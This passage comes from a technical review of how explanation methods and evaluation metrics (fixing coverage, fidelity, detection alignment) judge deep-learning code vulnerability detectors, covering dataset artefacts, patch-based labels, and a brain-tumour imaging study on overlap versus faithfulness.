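To investigate, *Beyond Fidelity* changed the detector while keeping the explanation methods the same. It retrained several detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from SARD. The functions in each pair had the same number of lines and differed mainly in the fixing statements, so the detectors had fewer irrelevant differences to learn. The study continued with the detectors that performed about as well as before. The table gives results for ReVeal with the seven highest-ranked nodes.

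| Method | Fixing coverage, before | Fixing coverage, after | Fidelity, before | Fidelity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| DeepLift | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| GNN-LRP (LRP for graphs) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

Retraining the detector raised GradCAM's coverage by 28 percentage points with no change to GradCAM itself, so the detector probably caused part of the earlier low coverage. The choice of method also matters, because coverage on the same retrained detector ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 across methods. Retraining raised coverage for four of the five methods on TokenLSTM, a token-based detector, but most changes were small on IVDetect, another graph network.

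Fidelity fell for all five methods on ReVeal, even where coverage rose, so it is a poor guide to coverage. The researchers' conclusion that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations in vulnerability detection is too strong, because fidelity measures something different from coverage, and redundant evidence in the retrained detector could also explain the fall.

The researchers also used a second approach that needs no explanation method. They masked the labelled statements directly and recorded how far the detector's score fell. Masking the fixing statements lowered the original TokenLSTM's score by 0.53, and masking the triggering statements lowered it by 0.14. TokenLSTM clearly used the fixing statements, but masking just the seven tokens that LRP ranked highest lowered the score by 0.76, so it also relied heavily on other code. LRP's low coverage of the fixing statements (0.23) may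 therefore reflect the model's behaviour fairly accurately. IVDetect also depended more on fixing statements (0.21) than on triggering ones (0.03).

This pattern makes sense because the triggering statement is often identical in the vulnerable and repaired versions. In the SARD example, line 9 stays the same when the repair enlarges `data`. Line 9 is therefore of little use to a detector trained to tell the two versions apart, even though a programmer would see the problem there.

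Researchers can also compare several explanation methods on the same verdict. If methods that work in different ways all mark the same irrelevant line, the detector probably relies on it. If they mark different irrelevant lines, it is more likely that at least some of the methods are wrong. *Beyond Fidelity* gives two examples, a flaw in tcpdump (CVE-2017-12898) and one in curl (CVE-2018-16842). ReVeal correctly flagged both functions, but none of five explanation methods marked the line that the patch changed, and their explanations differed widely. The cause is unclear because ReVeal may have relied on other lines, and some of the methods may also have misidentified those lines.

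Agreement between explanation methods would not be conclusive either, because they can share a bias. The Detection Alignment study and Al Debeyan and colleagues compute a line's relevance by adding up the scores of its tokens, so longer lines tend to get more relevance whatever the explanation method. Marchetto avoids this in one of his two thresholds by dividing by the number of tokens. The four relevance measures in the Detection Alignment study all gave low values, but the study doesn't report whether they favoured the same wrong lines.

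### Evidence that detectors learn artefacts

An artefact is a pattern that separates vulnerable from harmless functions in a dataset but is unrelated to the flaws themselves. The clearest evidence that detectors rely on artefacts comes from changing the code and checking whether their predictions change.

*Beyond Fidelity* describes a test using 100 correctly flagged samples for each of six types of weakness in SARD. The researchers repaired each sample by hand in a way that differed from the official repair, using only tokens that already appeared in the dataset. The seven detectors recognised 10% to 32% of these versions as safe, a rate 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the official repairs. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise SARD's usual repairs rather than what makes the code safe.

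The size of this gap is uncertain because at least one of the repairs appears to be faulty. In the SARD example, the researchers shrink the array that receives the copy to 50 characters. But as printed, line 10 still writes to that array's hundredth position, so the program still overflows and a detector would be right to flag it. If other repairs had similar faults, the detectors' true accuracy would be higher than reported.

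DeepWuKong is a smaller but cleaner example. Its preparation step replaces variable names with numbered placeholders, but a fault gave the same variables different numbers in a vulnerable function and its repaired version. DeepWuKong classified both correctly. When the researchers changed the numbering, it got both wrong, although this did not affect the program's behaviour.

They also made 100 random changes to each sample, each altering one to three tokens or nodes. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of the changes that reversed its verdict touched neither a triggering nor a fixing statement. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often random changes miss those statements. If the statements contain a tenth of the tokens, a random set of three tokens misses them 73% of the time. If 73% of the verdict-reversing changes also missed them, that would suggest that the detector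 is no more sensitive to those statements than to the rest of the code.

In the Detection Alignment study, a CodeBERT detector flagged a function whose labelled flaw was an unsafe `strcpy` in line 14, but it gave high relevance to other lines, including a `memcpy`. Line 14 scored 0.35 and the other lines 7.39 in total, so DA was 0.35 / 8.39, or 0.04. The researchers suspect that the detector had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities, because it appears in 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable training functions and `strcpy` in only 36. That is plausible, but `memcpy` may be more common in this code generally, which could be checked by counting how often it appears in the harmless functions.

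Al Debeyan and colleagues found that in 39% of LineVul's correct detections, at least one comment contributed to the prediction, even though comments don't affect what a program does. But their threshold for counting a contribution was so low that this finding would be likely even if the comments contributed very little. When they removed all comments and made other corrections to the data, LineVul's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96, so the comments were evidently not necessary for good performance.

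Their stronger evidence comes from the length of the input. LineVul reads only the first 512 tokens of a function, and 69% of BigVul's vulnerable lines come after that point. It still flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions, or 89%. Where all the vulnerable lines lie beyond the limit, a correct verdict must rest on something else. (The 69% is difficult to reconcile with the finding that 62% of vulnerable lines contributed, since a line that LineVul never reads has no relevance. The flawed lines may be concentrated in a few very long functions.)

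### Labels that come from patches

A patch shows which lines a programmer changed, but the flaw may be elsewhere. The SARD example can be repaired in three ways: enlarging `data` at lines 3 to 5, shrinking the receiving array at lines 6 to 8 (and correcting line 10), or copying only 50 characters at line 9. An explanation that marks only line 9 has a fixing coverage of 0 if the programmer chose either of the first two repairs and 1 if the programmer chose the third, although the code, the detector and the explanation are the same. Researchers who know several valid repairs could give an explanation credit for matching any of them.

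Patches that only add code cause a different problem. The repair for the Libxml2 overflow added a check at lines 24 and 25 and removed nothing. Marchetto labels only the statements that a patch removes, so under his rule this function would have no vulnerable lines. For BigVul, *Beyond Fidelity* also labels lines connected to the change by data or control flow. This would probably include line 23, which stores the value that the new check tests. But lines 6 and 8 are in `xmlStrlen`, which the patch did not change, so SmoothGrad would get no credit for marking the place where the counter overflows.

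Some patches change only comments and repair nothing. Al Debeyan and colleagues stripped the comments from BigVul, then removed every vulnerable function that had become identical to its patched version. This reduced the number of vulnerable functions by 29%, from 10,900 to 7,716. In the removed functions, an explanation could match the labelled lines only by marking comments.

With the cleaned data, the share of vulnerable lines that contributed to LineVul's verdicts rose from 62% to 68%. Al Debeyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector became more reliable. They may be right, but the cleaning also changed the labels, so some of the gain could come from removing lines that were wrongly labeled vulnerable. The researchers acknowledge that changed lines may not be the root cause of a vulnerability and say they know of no dataset that labels root causes.

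Other datasets have similar problems. Croft and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Fidelity*, found labelling errors in 20% to 71% of the vulnerabilities in real-world datasets. SARD's labels are cleaner because its creators recorded where each flaw takes effect, but its programs are much simpler than real software. Reporting results on both SARD and real-world datasets is therefore worthwhile.

### Better overlap without better faithfulness

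High overlap can mislead too, because the detector may have relied on other lines. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in medical images, where doctors' outlines of tumours take the place of labelled lines.

Researchers trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour from 3,064 scans of 233 patients. They then trained a second version with an added objective that rewards the network for keeping its GradCAM heatmaps consistent when a scan is flipped or cropped. The objective does not use the tumour outlines.

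| Measure | Ordinary training | Added objective | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Share of relevance inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Removing whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

The heatmaps matched the tumours better, but of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report overlap and faithfulness separately. Their evidence is modest because they used one dataset, one network, one explanation method and one random seed. The changes in insertion and deletion were also no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The experiment shows neither a consistent gain in faithfulness nor a loss.

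Their warning matters for a proposal in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* to use DA as a training signal, so that detectors learn to focus on vulnerable lines. A detector trained this way might learn to produce heatmaps that match the labels while still basing its predictions on artefacts. A high DA would then be weak evidence that the detector had learned what makes code vulnerable. Researchers could check for this by masking the labelled lines or testing the detector on repairs it has never seen.
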